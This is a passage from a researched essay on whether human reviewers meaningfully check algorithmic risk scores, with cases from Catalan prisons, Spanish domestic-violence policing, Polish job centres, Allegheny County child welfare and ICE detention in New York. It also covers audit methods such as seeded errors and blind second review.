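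One strike on that first day hit a girls' school in Minab and killed 156 civilians, including 120 children. According to O'Connor, media reports attributed the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. A longer check may not catch outdated intelligence either. If a file lists a school as a military site, an analyst who reads only the file will approve the strike whether the review takes 20 seconds or an hour. Ignored warnings would be a different failure, because someone would have noticed the mistake in time.

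Larry Lewis, who used to advise the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards". The Pentagon investigated the Minab strike but had not released its findings by late November 2026.

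## Risk scores in Spain and Poland that officials rarely change

Nobody has published override rates for Lavender, but they exist for three European systems that sort people by risk or need: RisCanvi in Catalan prisons, VioGén in Spanish police stations and a profiling tool in Polish job centres. Officials reportedly left at least 95% of each system's results unchanged. Such low override rates may be a sign of rubber-stamping, but they would also occur if officials properly checked an accurate system.

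### Where the three rates come from

Catalonia's prisons use RisCanvi to estimate several risks, including the risk that an inmate will commit another crime after release. Psychologists, social workers and other staff interview each inmate at least every six months and fill in a form with either 10 or 43 items. A fixed statistical formula converts their answers into a low, medium or high risk level. About 100 of the 750 daily users are "validators", who decide whether the level fits the information their colleagues entered. Jordi Camps, a Catalan justice official, said that the validators' level matches the software's "in 95% of cases, if not more", according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*.

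Camps didn't give the number of cases or the period behind the estimate, which covers only the risk level. Justice professionals decide separately on temporary leave and parole, and Camps said that a low level doesn't guarantee release and a high one doesn't prevent it. These professionals may depart from RisCanvi much more often than the validators do.

VioGén covers domestic violence against women in all of Spain except Catalonia and the Basque Country. When a woman reports her partner or former partner, a police officer records which of 35 risk indicators are present. The software then assigns one of five risk levels, from "unappreciated" to "extreme", which determines how much police protection she gets. *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms, reports that officers keep the assigned level in 95% of cases. Eticas took this figure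 from a 2014 work by Zurita Bayona, so it predates the March 2019 questionnaire that police were using at the time of the audit.

Eticas also writes at one point that 95% of police officers chose not to alter the score. That is a different claim, and data from Poland show how much the two figures can differ.

Polish job centres used their profiling tool from 2014 to 2019. A counsellor interviewed each unemployed person and ticked answers on a computer form. The software added up points and proposed one of three "profiles". People in profile II could apply for the widest range of help, such as training and subsidised jobs. Those in profile III, about a third of the total, could get almost none of this help. Counsellors could change the profile if they entered a reason, but the unemployed person had no right to appeal.

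Counsellors changed the proposed profile in 0.58% of cases during the tool's first half-year. This often-quoted figure comes from a Labour Ministry report. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021) cite the report in *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd* and specify that the percentage is of all profilings. The figure is not an average for 2014 to 2019, and the three researchers think changes probably became more common later.

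According to the same ministry report, 51.7% of counsellors had never changed a profile, and in 32% of job centres nobody had. Almost half of the counsellors had therefore used their power at least once, even though counsellors overall changed fewer than six profiles in every 1,000. (A ministry letter puts the share who had used it at 49.3%, slightly above the 48.3% that the report implies.) The 99.4% figure is the share of cases left unchanged, not the share of counsellors who never made a change.

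| System | Results left unchanged | Share of what | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| RisCanvi | 95% or more | Risk levels checked by validators | An official's statement to a journalist |
| VioGén | 95% | Police risk scores | A 2014 work cited by Eticas |
| Polish profiling | 99.4% | All profilings in the first half-year | A Labour Ministry report |

### The accurate-system objection

A formula shows how far an accurate system can explain a low override rate. Let *e* be the share of the system's outputs that are wrong, *d* the probability that a reviewer changes a wrong output, and *f* the probability that she changes a right one. Then:

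override rate = e·d + (1 − e)·f

If a reviewer changes 60% of wrong outputs and 1% of right ones, her override rate depends on how often the system is wrong. When 2% of outputs are wrong, she overrides 0.02 × 0.6 + 0.98 × 0.01, or 2.2%, of them. When 20% are wrong, she overrides 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.01, or 12.8%. The second rate is almost six times as high only because the system is worse, since she is equally careful in both cases. An auditor who ranked offices by override rate would therefore rate her poorly when her software is accurate.

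The objection is correct, but it doesn't show that any particular system is accurate. The formula has three unknowns, and an override rate gives only one equation. Each row of this table describes an invented office that reviews 1,000 cases and changes 50 of them, an override rate of 5%. The last column assumes that when reviewers change a wrong output, they always replace it with the right one.

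| Office | Wrong outputs | Wrong outputs corrected | Right outputs changed | Wrong decisions after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate system, careful reviewer | 50 | 40 | 10 | 20 |
| Poor system, passive reviewer | 400 | 44 | 6 | 362 |
| Fairly good system, reviewer who changes cases at random | 100 | 5 | 45 | 140 |

However, reviewers can't have corrected more errors than the number of outputs they changed, so the share of errors they caught, *d*, is at most the override rate divided by the error rate, *e*. With an override rate of 5%, reviewers could have caught every error if 5% of outputs were wrong, but at most a quarter of them if 20% were wrong. At Poland's override rate of 0.58%, they could have caught at most 12% of the errors even if only one profile in 20 was wrong.

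Whether the objection succeeds therefore depends on *e*, which someone has to measure independently of the override rate. Measuring *d* and *f* separately is even better, as researchers were able to do in Allegheny County's child-welfare screening.

### Why RisCanvi's wrong predictions don't settle the matter

RisCanvi looks like a system for which *e* is known. A 2014 official report gave it a sensitivity of 77% and a specificity of 57%. They mean the following:

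- Sensitivity is the share of people who reoffended whom the tool had rated medium or high risk. Of every 100 who reoffended, it had flagged 77.
- Specificity is the share of people who did not reoffend whom the tool had rated low risk. Of every 100 who stayed out of trouble, it had rated 57 low.

AlgorithmWatch defines specificity correctly but reverses the definition of sensitivity, stating that 77 of every 100 inmates rated medium or high risk went on to reoffend. That can't be right, because the same article reports that over four in five predictions of reoffending were wrong. The article also mislabels this as an "82% false-positive rate". The 82% is the share of flagged people who did not reoffend, while the false-positive rate, the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool flagged, is 43%.

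Taken together, the three percentages imply that about 11% of the inmates reoffended. For 1,000 inmates, the results would look like this:

| | Reoffended | Did not reoffend | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated medium or high | 85 | 383 | 468 |
| Rated low | 25 | 507 | 532 |
| Total | 110 | 890 | 1,000 |

In 408 cases (383 + 25), or 41%, the tool's rating did not match what happened. If the error rate *e* were 41% and validators changed at most 5% of the levels, they would have corrected no more than about 12% of the errors. That seems to prove they were rubber-stamping.

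But most of the 408 are not errors that a validator could have corrected. In the table, 18% of the flagged inmates reoffended, compared with 5% of those rated low, so the tool did identify a group with almost four times the risk. A validator who knew that an inmate had an 18% chance of reoffending would be right to rate him above someone with a 5% chance, even if he never reoffended.

To judge a reviewer, we need to know the rate of detectable errors, meaning those a competent person could have recognised at the time. For example, a colleague might have entered another inmate's record, or overlooked something in the interview that plainly affected the inmate's risk. If 3% of RisCanvi's levels had a detectable error, and validators corrected 80% of those and changed 1% of the rest, they would override 3.4% of levels. That is consistent with Camps's "95% of cases, if not more", even though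 the validators would be working honestly and fairly carefully with a tool that predicts poorly.

These figures are invented, and nobody has published RisCanvi's rate of detectable errors. However, a weak tool leaves much room for improvement, so a reviewer who knows relevant things that the form omits should disagree with it fairly often. Antonio Andrés Pueyo, a psychologist who helped create RisCanvi, said that staff would not assess an illiterate Afghan inmate the same way as one who was an industrial engineer, whatever the software's output. If staff often have such knowledge, 95% agreement is surprisingly high. But they may use it later, when they decide on leave or parole, without changing the risk level.

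The accuracy figures and Camps's estimate also apply to different versions of the tool. After the 2014 report, the prison department adjusted the boundaries between risk levels to reduce the number of people flagged unnecessarily. *El Estado algorítmico y la abdicación del criterio humano* (Martínez Cristóbal, 2026) reports that an independent audit published in 2024 still recorded many false positives and false negatives. Those are also prediction errors, so they can't be used as *e* either. To estimate detectable errors, the department would need experienced staff to recheck a random sample of files without seeing the risk level the software assigned.

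### VioGén's officers could only raise the score

VioGén's rules limit the override rate. Eticas reports that officers could raise a case's risk level but not lower it. If that rule applied when Zurita Bayona's data were collected, the 5% of scores that officers changed were all raised.

Because officers can only raise scores, 95% agreement is less suspicious than it sounds. Suppose 10% of scores were wrong, half of them too high and half too low. An officer who spotted every mistake could correct only the scores that were too low and would leave 95% of all scores unchanged. The rule is sensible, since giving a woman too little protection is much worse than giving her too much. But it means that the override rate doesn't show whether officers noticed scores that were too high.

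The override rate does provide some information about scores that were too low, because nearly all cases could have been moved to a higher level. At the end of 2021, 87% of active cases were at the two lowest levels and fewer than 1% were at the two highest.

Martínez Cristóbal argues, without new data, that officials are reluctant to contradict a score because of how blame falls. An official who departs from the score has to justify the decision and will take the blame alone if something goes wrong, while one who follows it can point to the software. The argument is persuasive in the case of a prison official considering leave for an inmate rated high risk. His police example is an officer who lowers a violent man's risk level before the man attacks again, but the rule described by Eticas would have prevented the officer from lowering it. An officer who raises a level has little to fear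 from a bad outcome, so blame alone should lead officers to raise scores more often.

Workload is more likely to deter officers from raising a score. Police had to reassess a low-risk case every 60 days and a medium-risk case every 30. They also had to provide specific protection measures in cases rated medium or higher. An officer who raised a score could therefore give her own force more work. Eticas mentions a report that officers relied on the score more heavily when the pandemic added to their workload, but gives no figures for the effect.

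The scarcity of police also affects what counts as a wrong score. VioGén's designers set the boundaries between risk levels partly to match the number of cases at each level to the available resources. An officer might believe that a woman rated low needs protection even though the software applied its rules correctly. The officer would then be disagreeing with the boundary, and it is unclear whether an auditor should count that as a detectable error.

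Other errors are clearer, such as when a woman says she was threatened with a knife and the officer records that no weapon was involved. Another officer could find this error by comparing the form with her statement. If the officer who filled in the form also reviews the result, he will probably repeat his mistake, since the risk level will look right for the answers he gave.

Spain has since replaced this version. In January 2025, the Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad (2025), the part of the Interior Ministry responsible for the police, issued Instruction 1/2025, which established a new protocol for assessing and managing risk. The system appears as VioGén-2 in an agreement with Andalusia, published as *Resolución de 3 de junio de 2025, de la Secretaría General Técnica* (Boletín Oficial del Estado, 2025). The 95% figure predates the change by more than a decade, so it does not show how officers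 use the new system. Eticas's account of the upward-only rule also does not establish what officers may change now.

### Poland's ministry used the override rate as proof of accuracy

In Poland, the argument that staff rarely changed profiles because the tool was accurate was circular. The ministry never ran a standard test of whether its tool measured a person's "employment potential", as it was supposed to. In its reports, it instead argued that the tool worked because staff did not object en masse, and it treated changed profiles as a sign of mistakes. Since counsellors had changed only 0.58% of profiles, the tool appeared accurate. But a low override rate shows that a system is accurate only if reviewers correct most of its errors, and the ministry had reason to doubt that they did. Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues found that the report containing the 0.58% figure also noted that staff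 avoided making changes.

There were other reasons to doubt the tool's accuracy. More points meant a greater distance from the job market, and the tool gave seven points for speaking no foreign language but only two for having been out of work for one to two years. Its designers adjusted the points to raise a statistic called Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely the answers to different questions go together. A high alpha doesn't show that people are in the right profile. The designers also decided in advance roughly what share of people should fall into each profile (15%, 70% and 15% in one version) and drew the boundaries to match.

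All this suggests a bad tool, but it doesn't give a value for *e*. Nobody had properly defined employment potential, so there was no correct profile to compare the software's result with. RisCanvi's predictions can at least be checked against later crimes. An independent expert in Poland could have judged whether a jobseeker would benefit from training, but that is not quite what the software was supposed to measure.

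### Why counsellors left the profiles alone

Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025) argues in *How Context Matters* that research on why people follow software has focused on the limits of human thinking and neglected working conditions. From her study of the Polish job centres, she identifies four kinds of influence on how well staff oversee an algorithm: policy, organisation, professionalism and technology.

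According to an earlier article by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, counsellors could accept a profile without explanation but had to type a justification to change one. The software displayed a warning, highlighted in green, that it recorded every change, and the ministry could inspect these records. Accepting the profile was therefore easier and less risky for a counsellor who was unsure about it.

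Counsellors also had little time to think about the result. In 2014, there were an average of 234 unemployed people per counsellor. The software's records for that December show an average interview of 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each of the 16 questions counsellors had to fill in. In 2015, 69% of interviews took four minutes or less. Those times cover the entire interview, so the time left for reviewing the result must have been much shorter.

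Some short interviews have an innocent explanation. When the tool was introduced, job centres had to profile everyone already registered, and counsellors might not have needed to ask every question of people they knew well. But counsellors could also be wrong about these people, and sometimes inferred from past refusals of job offers that someone lacked motivation, although there could have been many reasons for refusing. Jobseekers had no chance to correct such mistakes because counsellors were told to keep the form and its list of answers hidden.

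The ministry itself concluded that the procedure was discouraging counsellors from changing profiles. In November 2014, it added a list of ready-made reasons they could select when they made a change. This would have been unnecessary if the ministry had thought the 0.58% figure only reflected how rarely the tool was wrong.

In a 2019 survey, Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues asked one counsellor in each of 190 job centres what they did when a profile seemed wrong to them.

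| How often the counsellor corrected a profile that seemed wrong | Share of counsellors |
|---|---|
| Always | 18% |
| Mostly | 40% |
| About half the time | 9% |
| Mostly not | 24% |
| Never | 9% |

A third of them therefore usually or always let a profile stand when they thought it was wrong. Automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer too much, can't fully explain this, because these counsellors had noticed a problem.

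A reviewer has to notice an error and then act on it to correct it, so *d* is the probability of noticing multiplied by the probability of then acting. The survey helps to separate the two. If "mostly" means three-quarters of the time and "mostly not" a quarter, the average counsellor acted in about 59% of the cases where she had doubts. If she noticed only half of the wrong profiles, *d* would be about 29%. Better training might help her notice more of them, but would do little about the paperwork that stopped her from acting.

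If counsellors in 2014 had acted on their doubts at the survey's rate of 59%, the 0.58% figure would mean they thought only about 1% of profiles were wrong. They probably acted on their doubts less often at first, since the ministry itself observed that they avoided changes. Counsellors may also have exaggerated in the survey, since few people like to admit that they sign off on decisions they believe are mistaken.

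### Changing the answers instead of the profile

The Polish override rate also misses much of the counsellors' influence, because they supplied most of the information the software used to produce its result. The form listed more than 20 possible answers to a question about what made it hard for the person to find work, but homelessness and a criminal record were not among them, and there was no option for "other". In the 2019 survey, 61% of counsellors said they came across answers that were not on the list in at least half of their interviews.

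A counsellor then had to improvise. One told Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska that for a homeless person she might tick "too much competition" if the only problem was the lack of an address, or "lack of job-search skills and self-presentation" if the problem was hygiene. Another approach was to make sure a homeless person ended up in profile III whatever the score. Different answers carried different points, so two counsellors could hear the same story and get different profiles, and the log would record both as agreement with the software.

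Niklas reports in *Profiling the unemployed* that some counsellors adjusted the profile to what the unemployed person wanted, while many others treated the computer's result as final. A counsellor who knew how the form worked could get the profile she wanted by choosing answers that produced it, without typing a justification or appearing in the ministry's records. The 0.58% is therefore a minimum for how often counsellors deliberately determined the result.

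Being able to influence the score through the answers they record doesn't make counsellors' review a better safeguard. A counsellor who ticks "too much competition" for a homeless man may help or harm him, and neither he nor a supervisor would notice. The same could happen in the two Spanish systems, where prison staff and police officers also enter the information behind the score. An auditor could test how much the answers depend on the counsellor by sending actors with identical life stories to several job centres and comparing what the counsellors record.

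## Child-welfare screening in Allegheny County: overrides when the score was wrong

The override rates from Catalonia, Spain and Poland are hard to interpret because nobody knows which of the systems' outputs were wrong. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a fault in the child-welfare software meant that, for more than two years, staff saw some risk scores calculated from faulty data. Researchers later obtained the correct scores and compared what staff had done when the score was right and when it was wrong.

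### How the tool works

When someone calls the county's hotline with concerns about a child, a call screener decides whether to "screen in" the report, the county's term for sending an investigator to the family. State law requires an investigation of some allegations, such as sexual abuse, so screeners have a choice mainly in cases of suspected neglect.

Since August 2016, screeners have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a statistical model that draws on county records about the people named in a report, such as earlier welfare contacts and criminal history. The tool gives a score from 1 (lowest risk) to 20. The screener takes the call, looks the family up in the county's database and enters the details before she runs the tool, so she has a chance to form her own view of the family before seeing the score.

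The first version of the tool predicted whether the county would place each child outside the home and whether somebody would report the child again. It showed the screener the highest score that any child in the report received on either prediction. If a placement score reached 18, the tool also flagged the report for "mandatory" investigation, although a supervisor could still override the flag.

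Screeners spent an average of 25 to 35 minutes taking a call and writing it up, according to Cheng and Chouldechova's *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022). That average doesn't show how long they thought about the score, but they had much more time to learn about a case than the Cigna doctors or the Polish counsellors.

Because of the fault, database queries for the model's input data sometimes returned zero when the true number was higher, so the model could score a family with a long welfare history as if it had none. Most of the errors were small, and more scores were too low than too high. Screeners did not know about the fault, which lasted until February 2019, but they could see the correct records in the database. A careful screener could therefore have recognised that a family's score was too low.

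A "wrong" score here is one that differs from what the model would have produced with correct data. A correctly calculated score can still predict a child's future badly, as RisCanvi's scores often did with prisoners' futures.

### Two teams with the same override rate

A hypothetical example shows why it helps to know which scores were wrong. Two teams each review 2,000 yes-or-no outputs from the same system, which is wrong in 80 cases (4%). Each team overrides 100 outputs (5%), but one chooses its overrides carefully and the other picks them at random.

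| | Selective team | Random team |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs overridden | 62 of 80 (78%) | 4 of 80 (5%) |
| Right outputs overridden | 38 of 1,920 (2%) | 96 of 1,920 (5%) |
| All outputs overridden | 100 of 2,000 (5%) | 100 of 2,000 (5%) |
| Wrong decisions after review | 56 | 172 |

Without any review, 80 decisions would be wrong. The selective team reduces that to 56, while the random team more than doubles it. An auditor who saw only the 5% override rate couldn't tell the teams apart, but would see the difference after splitting that rate by whether the output was right.

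Comparing override rates for wrong and right outputs also addresses the objection that an accurate system leaves a reviewer little to change. A team that checks its cases should override wrong outputs much more often than right ones, however rare the wrong ones are.

### What the screeners did

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) made this comparison for 11,802 reports from the tool's first 17 months. It left out reports without a score and reports where screeners had no choice, such as those about families already under investigation.

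For reports that scored too low to be flagged, the tool gave screeners a number but no recommendation to override. The researchers therefore grouped reports by displayed score. If screeners had followed the score blindly, they would have investigated the same share of each group whether the score was right or wrong. But among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low and about 30% of the rest.

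A true override rate can be calculated for flagged reports. Staff overrode 34% of all flags, and 43% of those that the tool would not have shown with correct data. A difference in this direction would be expected if staff were catching errors, but it is weak evidence. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) counted only 41 wrongly flagged reports in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, a follow-up with largely the same data. With a sample that small, an observed rate of 43% is compatible with an underlying rate from about 28% to 58%.

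The evidence about missing flags is better. Among reports that should have had a flag, screeners investigated about the same share regardless of the score they saw, even when the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low.

The investigations also suggest that screeners were right to distrust many of the low scores. Among investigated reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the county offered services to more than half of the families whose score had been too low, compared with 15% of the others. Investigators never saw the score, so it could not have influenced them directly. The comparison covers only families that screeners chose to investigate, and nobody knows what investigators would have found in the rest.

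### Did the screeners notice the errors?

A screener who ignored the tool completely would produce much the same pattern. She would investigate high-risk families because of what she heard on the phone and read in the database, whether or not the score was wrong.

However, the screeners seem to have given the score some weight without simply obeying it. Before the tool was introduced, they investigated 58% of the reports that would have qualified for a flag. Afterwards they investigated 71%, with a sharp rise in the month of the launch. The share of all reports they investigated stayed at around 45%. De-Arteaga and colleagues knew of no other change in policy or in the type of calls that could explain the rise.

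A more difficult problem is that the errors were not random. Fogliato and colleagues could partly predict the size of the error from other facts about the case, so families whose scores were too low may have been riskier in ways that even the correct score missed.

Their results support this suspicion. Among reports with the same *correct* score, the odds of an investigation were about 1.7 times as high when the displayed score was too low. A low score shouldn't make screeners more worried, so they were probably reacting to something else about these families. Investigators also found more reason to act in these cases. The gap between 60% and 30% therefore probably overstates how well screeners compensated for the fault itself, but it is still strong evidence that they weren't following the score blindly.

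The screeners may never have realized the scores were wrong. Many could have formed a view of the family during the call and given little weight to a score that surprised them. This would protect the family as well as recognizing the error would, but it wouldn't help anyone discover the fault, which went uncorrected for two and a half years. A supervisor who tracked how often low-scoring families turned out to need services might have spotted it sooner.

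### Scores that were too high

Cheng and Chouldechova studied 14,475 reports from December 2016 to July 2018. They compared reports with the same displayed score and controlled for other factors, such as the type of allegation and the supervisor.

| Displayed score | Change in the chance of an investigation, compared with a correct score |
|---|---|
| Too low | 12 percentage points higher |
| Too high | 4 percentage points lower |

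Screeners therefore compensated about three times as much for scores that were too low as for scores that were too high. Cheng and Chouldechova suggest that staff would rather investigate a family unnecessarily than miss a child in danger, and that scores that are too high may be harder to recognise. The second explanation makes sense for this fault, because a screener who sees a low score next to a long welfare history has a clear reason to doubt it, but there may be no such clue when the score is too high.

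The follow-up by Fogliato and colleagues also gives some reason to worry about unnecessary investigations. Screeners appeared more likely to investigate a family when the tool wrongly flagged it than when the tool showed no flag, and investigations after a wrong flag seemed less likely to lead to services. With only 41 cases, neither result met the researchers' standard for statistical significance.

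This doesn't contradict the earlier finding that staff overrode wrong flags more often than flags in general. A screener can be suspicious of a wrong flag and still let it influence her. Suppose she would investigate 40% (an invented figure) of low-risk families without a flag, 57% of similar families with a wrong flag, and 66% of families with a flag of any kind. She can partly tell wrong flags from right ones, but the wrong flags still lead to 17 extra investigations per 100 wrongly flagged families. To measure this harm, an auditor must compare wrongly flagged cases with similar unflagged ones, as well as with rightly flagged ones.

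### Who overrode the tool, and why

De-Arteaga and colleagues wondered whether the screeners did well because they had learned the job before the tool existed. New staff might lack the habit of checking the database themselves. Cheng and Chouldechova could test this because 16 of the screeners in their data had started after the tool's launch and had each handled at least 300 reports.

The new screeners followed the score slightly more closely. Each extra point raised their chance of investigating by about 1.1 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for experienced staff. But when an unflagged report's score was too low, new staff were 15 percentage points more likely to investigate than if the score had been correct, and experienced staff were 14 points more likely. The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant. The new screeners worked alongside experienced colleagues,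 so an office made up entirely of new staff might not do as well.

The screeners' independence also narrowed the racial gap in investigation rates. Fogliato and colleagues calculated that if the tool had selected the highest-scoring reports, with the total number of investigations unchanged, 66% of reports involving Black children and 51% of the others would have been investigated. The actual figures were 62% and 53%. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, by another research team, reached a similar conclusion, which held up when Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the analysis with updated data from the county.

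Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan object in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (2026) that comparing people with the tool alone is "purely theoretical", since the county never meant the tool to work without people. The objection is reasonable when deciding whether the county should have introduced the tool. But the comparison is the right way to test whether a review is nominal, because a nominal review would have reproduced the tool's decisions.

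*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) uses verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions, which give some idea of why they disagree with scores. The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores but disregarded those in the middle. They rarely changed a decision to match the score, and when they disagreed with it, they said that the algorithm put too much weight on the past or lacked context.

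These may be good reasons, but a caseworker could give them just as easily for overriding a correct score as a wrong one. So the log of override reasons that the ICO recommends can help readers understand how reviewers think, but is less useful for showing that their overrides are correct.

### The tool's current status

The county has since changed the model and the screen that staff see. The current version predicts only whether a judge will order a child's removal from the home within two years. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), screeners no longer see a number in the highest-risk and lowest-risk cases:

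- If the score is 18 to 20 and there is a child under 16, the screener sees a "high-risk" label, and the software selects an investigation by default.
- If the score is 1 to 12 and every child is at least seven, she sees a "low-risk" label, and the software selects no investigation by default.

The department says supervisors can override both defaults and "do so regularly", but it gives no current rate. According to an earlier study it cites, supervisors overrode about a quarter of the original mandatory flags. That is far above the 5% or less reported for the Spanish and Polish tools, but it doesn't show that they overrode the right cases.

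In July 2026, Rittenhouse and colleagues still described the tool as in use, although their data end in 2019. The department cites the study of the fault as evidence that its staff do not rely too heavily on the tool, but that study covers the old version, which set no default for low-risk families. A default of no investigation could make screeners less likely to question a score that is too low, the kind of error they handled best. Since the county has fixed the fault, testing this would require another source of known errors.

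### Planting errors on purpose

A seeded error is a known mistake that an auditor places among ordinary cases to see whether reviewers catch it. Seeding gives an organisation the information that Allegheny County got by accident. If the auditor chose the cases at random, the altered cases would be no riskier on average than the rest, which would avoid the main weakness of the Allegheny data.

Airports have long used a version of this test. Security officers almost never see a bomb in the X-ray images of bags they check, so their ordinary work reveals little about whether they would notice one. Many airports use threat-image projection, in which software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. Many countries require it, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022).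 Airports use it to make officers better at detecting threats and to identify those who miss too many.

A few seeded errors are enough to reveal a reviewer who isn't examining the cases. A reviewer who overrides 5% of cases at random has only about a 1.6% chance of catching four or more of 20 seeded errors. The selective team in the table above would normally catch about 15 or 16. But 20 seeded errors give only a rough estimate of a reviewer's detection rate. If she catches 15, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 53% to 89%.

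The auditor must also check how the reviewer handles correct outputs. A reviewer who overrides everything will catch every seeded error, so a high detection rate is weak evidence of careful review unless she also accepts most correct outputs.

The result also depends on whether the seeded errors resemble real ones. Auditors may plant obvious mistakes, such as another child's records in a file, because everyone can agree that they are wrong. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of obvious errors and 25% of subtle ones. A test with only obvious errors would show a detection rate of 90%. But if only a fifth of real errors are obvious, reviewers catch 38% of all real errors (0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 25%).

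Reviewers may also recognise the test. Riz à Porta and colleagues note that projected images sometimes look unrealistic because of visual flaws or implausible scenarios. An officer could learn to spot the flaws and score well while still missing real weapons.

Even convincing seeded errors can change how people work. If real errors occur once in 1,000 cases and an auditor adds one in every 50, reviewers find errors about 20 times as often and may become more alert. This helps airports, which want alert officers, but it is a problem for someone investigating past decisions, because a good result after seeding begins doesn't show that reviewers were equally careful before.

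### The danger to real cases

An airport can test officers with images of bombs fairly safely, because an officer who misses one lets through only a harmless bag. In child welfare, an auditor who lowered the score of a child in real danger could cause the county to leave that child without help, and raising a score could lead to an unnecessary investigation of a family. De-Arteaga and colleagues therefore considered a randomised trial of wrong scores unethical and saw the accidental fault as a rare opportunity.

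One safeguard is for someone who knows about the planted error to hold the decision until the test is over. This could work for insurance claims, where an hour's delay usually does little harm, but it is riskier when a child may need help the same day. The person holding the decision could also make a mistake.

A county could also test screeners on copies of closed cases, some with altered scores, without affecting any family. But screeners would probably realise that the cases weren't live, and De-Arteaga and colleagues warn that people may behave differently when their decisions are hypothetical. If screeners caught the errors, the test would show that they can, but they might still miss them at the end of a busy shift. It would be more informative if they missed the errors, because people who do so when they know they're being tested are unlikely to do better in their normal work.

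### Blind second review

Instead of planting errors, an office can give a random sample of real cases to a second reviewer who sees neither the system's output nor the first reviewer's decision. Where her answer differs from the system's, an auditor checks whether the first reviewer overrode the system. This test covers the errors that actually occur, whether obvious or subtle.

The main weakness is that the second reviewer makes mistakes too. Suppose the system is wrong in 40 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases, and the second reviewer is right 95% of the time, whether or not the system is. She will disagree with the system in about 86 cases:

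- 38 in which the system is wrong and she is right (95% of 40)
- 48 in which the system is right and she is wrong (5% of 960)

A perfect first reviewer would have overridden the system in only 38 of the 86 disagreements, or 44%. An auditor who treated the second reviewer's answers as correct would wrongly conclude that the first reviewer had missed more than half of the system's errors. To avoid this, the office needs experts to settle the disagreements without knowing which answer came from the system.

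The result might also depend on who does the second review. Cheng and Chouldechova found that experienced screeners were more likely to investigate than new ones for reports with the same score and similar allegations. At a score of 13, the gap was about six percentage points. Supervisors may have given experienced staff harder cases, but part of the gap could be a real difference in judgement. If so, an experienced second reviewer would judge more scores too low than a new one would.

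A second reviewer who works only from the file will miss anything the screener left out. If the screener forgot to record that the caller had heard a child screaming, both reviews may look sound on paper. The second reviewer would need a recording of the call to find the omission.

Blind review also takes more work than planting errors. At half an hour per case, rechecking 1,000 cases would take 500 hours and find about 40 system errors, while an auditor could plant 40 directly. An office could reduce the work by rechecking more of the cases where it expects mistakes, such as low-scoring families with a long welfare history. It should still include some ordinary cases chosen at random, because the Allegheny fault affected scores that nobody had thought to question.

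## Immigration detention in New York: release rates as proof in court

Someone suing a government agency can't plant errors among its cases or arrange a blind second review. In *Velesaca v. Decker*, the plaintiffs' lawyers relied mainly on records of decisions by the New York office of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). They compared these with the office's decisions from a few years earlier and convinced a federal judge that ICE had probably adopted an unannounced policy of releasing almost nobody.

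### What the software and the officer each do

The law requires ICE to detain some of the people it arrests for deportation, such as those with certain criminal convictions. For others, an officer can choose detention, a bond of at least $1,500 or release without a bond. To be released, the person must satisfy the officer that they are not dangerous and will attend their hearings. ICE accepted that officers must consider each of these cases individually, so automatically detaining everyone in this second group would be unlawful even if most of them were dangerous.

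Since 2013, ICE has used software called the Risk Classification Assessment (RCA), whose factors include family and community ties, according to the Bronx Times. It adds up points for facts about the person, rates their flight risk and danger to the public as low, medium or high, and makes a recommendation. An officer and a supervisor each record whether they agree, and a supervisor makes the final decision.

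At first, the RCA could recommend release, release on bond, or detention without bond, or it could leave the choice to a supervisor. ICE removed the bond recommendation in about 2015 and the release recommendation in June 2017.

### The fall in releases

The New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU) sued ICE under the Freedom of Information Act for its records. David Hausman, a doctoral student at Stanford, analysed the records, and the judge quotes his results in *Opinion & Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (Hellerstein, 2020). The table counts people whom ICE released or offered a bond. The last column shows how many there would have been in the second period if the earlier rates had continued.

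| RCA rating | January 2013 to June 5, 2017 | June 6, 2017 to September 2019 | Expected in the second period at the earlier rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low flight risk and low danger | 409 of 874 (47%) | 12 of 322 (3.7%) | 151 |
| All other ratings | 3,537 of 12,658 (28%) | 101 of 6,579 (1.5%) | 1,838 |
| Everyone | 3,946 of 13,532 (29%) | 113 of 6,901 (1.6%) | 1,989 |

According to the complaint, the release rate for low-risk people fell from 47% to 3%, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Velesaca v. Decker* quotes those figures. They are not comparable, because the 47% includes people offered a bond and the 3% does not. The rate fell from 47% to 3.7% with bond offers included in both periods, or from 40% to 2.8% without them. Hausman also gives two totals for the second period, 6,788 and 6,901. The difference of 113 equals the number released or offered a bond, so 6,788 is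 probably the number detained.

The 1.6% rate would have been much weaker evidence alone. ICE could have replied that its New York officers mostly arrest people who are dangerous or likely to disappear, and that nobody knows the right release rate for such a group. The earlier figures provide a benchmark, because the same office had released or offered a bond to 29% under the same law. That earlier rate may have been too lenient, but if officers were still deciding case by case, either the cases or the standards must have changed a great deal, and ICE was well placed to explain how.

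### ICE's explanations

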